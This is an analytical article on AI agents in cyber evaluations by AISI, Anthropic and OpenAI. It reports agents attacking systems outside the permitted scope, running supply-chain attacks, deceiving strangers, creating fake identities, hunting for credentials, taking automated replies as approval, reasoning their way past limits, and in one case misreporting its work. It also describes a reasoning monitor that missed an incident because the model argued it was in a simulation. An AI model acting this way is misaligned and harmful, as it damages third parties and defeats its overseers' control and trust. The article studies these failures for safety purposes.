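Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents pursued any goal beyond solving the exercise, so these were not the rash early bids for power that the early-warning forecast predicts. It also found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. However, the agent that AISI caught did alter its earlier activity, and it ran on the same model that caused the worst of Anthropic's incidents.

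### Faulty tests, missing safeguards and training

AISI and the developers agree that the tests contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going outside the permitted systems. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying to abandon its task and finding that it couldn't, so its persistence came at least partly from the set-up.

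The instructions also left gaps. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. AISI concedes that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet, because it had not thought models with alignment training would need such instructions. Most people would know without being told that an exercise on a simulated network doesn't entitle them to deceive a stranger. An agent that needs every such limit spelled out has little restraint of its own, even if it obeys the limits it is given.

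OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is relevant to how likely such attacks are in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why the agents attempted them.

Training is the most important explanation for how capability relates to persistence. Soares's argument suggests that if developers reward models only for finishing tasks, the models will learn to get past obstacles. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

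Anthropic searched its training records for the cause. It distinguished biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, from recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the training didn't seem to reward them directly. Adding more exercises aimed at alignment reduced them. These findings are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably teaches models to reason this way. They are less informative about recklessness, which rewards for finishing tasks seem more likely to strengthen.

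### Attempts and successes

AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, would behave similarly (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Other language models simulated the entire environment, so the agents could not harm anyone. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. The agents had to complete a hacking exercise, and AISI looked for supply-chain attacks outside the permitted systems. These attacks target software that other people rely on.

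According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, so its 0% rate is less certain than the other two figures.

It is tempting to conclude that Astra was more than four times as willing as Sol to attack forbidden targets. But a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to carry it out:

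share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

The invented figures below all give roughly the results that AISI found, about 29% for Astra and 6% for Sol.

| Possible explanation | Runs in which Astra tries | Astra's success when it tries | Runs in which Sol tries | Sol's success when it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally willing, Sol less skilled | 30% | 97% | 30% | 21% |
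| Equally skilled, Sol less willing | 30% | 97% | 6.5% | 97% |
| Sol more willing but much less skilled | 30% | 97% | 60% | 10.5% |

The completion rates show only that Astra tried in at least 29.2% of runs and Sol in at least 6.3%. AISI has also distinguished attempts from successes in its work on cheating. In July, it reported that models had tried to cheat in all its evaluations of hacking ability but that, as far as it knew, none had succeeded without being caught.

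Later results make it plausible that Astra was much more skilled than Sol. In December, AISI published a test called Zero Energy, in which models had to take over part of a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If the gap was similarly wide in September, Sol could have attempted forbidden attacks as often as Astra but completed far fewer.

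The gap may have been narrower in September, though. Zero Energy ran on working computer systems, whereas in the earlier test a language model simulated the result of each action, so a clumsy attack might have succeeded if it looked plausible.

AISI also wrote that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models. These included steps short of a completed attack, such as creating fake identities, which is some evidence that Astra was more willing to act without authorisation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a more skilled agent gets further into each attack and so has more chances to take such steps. A better measure would be how often each model takes its first unauthorised step.

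Even a count of attempts would not measure restraint alone. Sol may have stayed within bounds because it never thought of the attack, or because it expected to fail. AISI could control for skill by giving each model an out-of-scope shortcut easy enough for all of them to use, such as an unprotected file on a system they had been told to leave alone. If opening the file would finish the task and a model still left it unopened, lack of skill could not be the reason.

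#### Asking for permission

Astra also seemed more restrained than the older models in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking first is useful only if the agent would accept a refusal, which a reply of "no" would have tested.

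AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets on the internet. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes went ahead with actions it recognised were out of scope, reasoning that they were harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

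Two features of the test may have raised the rates. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the unauthorised attack followed a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have given the agent reason to think the permitted route was closed. AISI's main concern was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation. An agent that knows this has less reason to hold back, though an unauthorised attack would still disobey its instructions.

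### Better behaviour and greater potential harm

OpenAI, however, claimed that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on its own simulation of its staff's programming work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that reviewers flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. Although Astra had fewer flagged problems overall, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

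AISI and OpenAI may both be right. Most programming tasks have a permitted solution, so a model gains little by overstepping. In a hard hacking exercise, the permitted solution may be slow or unavailable, and the agent is already using the skills that an unauthorised attack requires. A model could therefore overstep less often in everyday work and still complete more unauthorised attacks when an exercise gives it an incentive.

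Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also generally become less common across Anthropic's released models since the Claude 4 series, and these two models show the least. If capability alone caused this kind of misbehaviour, the newest models should have been among the worst.

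The comparison has two weaknesses. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on several related tests, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal. The newer models also stated that their environment was simulated before every harmful action they took. They were correct this time, so the result can't show whether they would stop in a real network or reason their way into continuing, as Mythos 5 did.

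Newer versions do not always meet their developers' standards. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for accurately telling users what work it had done. This doesn't show that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6, since OpenAI may have raised its bar after the summer's incidents.

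A model that oversteps less often can still do more harm in total, because people give a more capable model harder work, more access and less supervision. Suppose an older model oversteps seriously in 13 out of every 10,000 tasks. Its tasks are short and its access is limited, so each case costs £100 to put right, for a total of £1,300. Its successor oversteps seriously in 6 out of every 10,000 tasks, but its users let it run for days on their company's servers, and each case costs £5,000. The total is £30,000, about 23 times as much.

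Greater skill can also make each incident more harmful. Earlier OpenAI models stopped when they met a sandbox, so they did no harm outside it. Skill can make misbehaviour harder to detect too. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about being in a simulation were persuasive.

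Tests before release may miss such failures because they are usually shorter than the work that follows. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The runs in Anthropic's four hacking incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a one-day review would have ended before a typical run finished.
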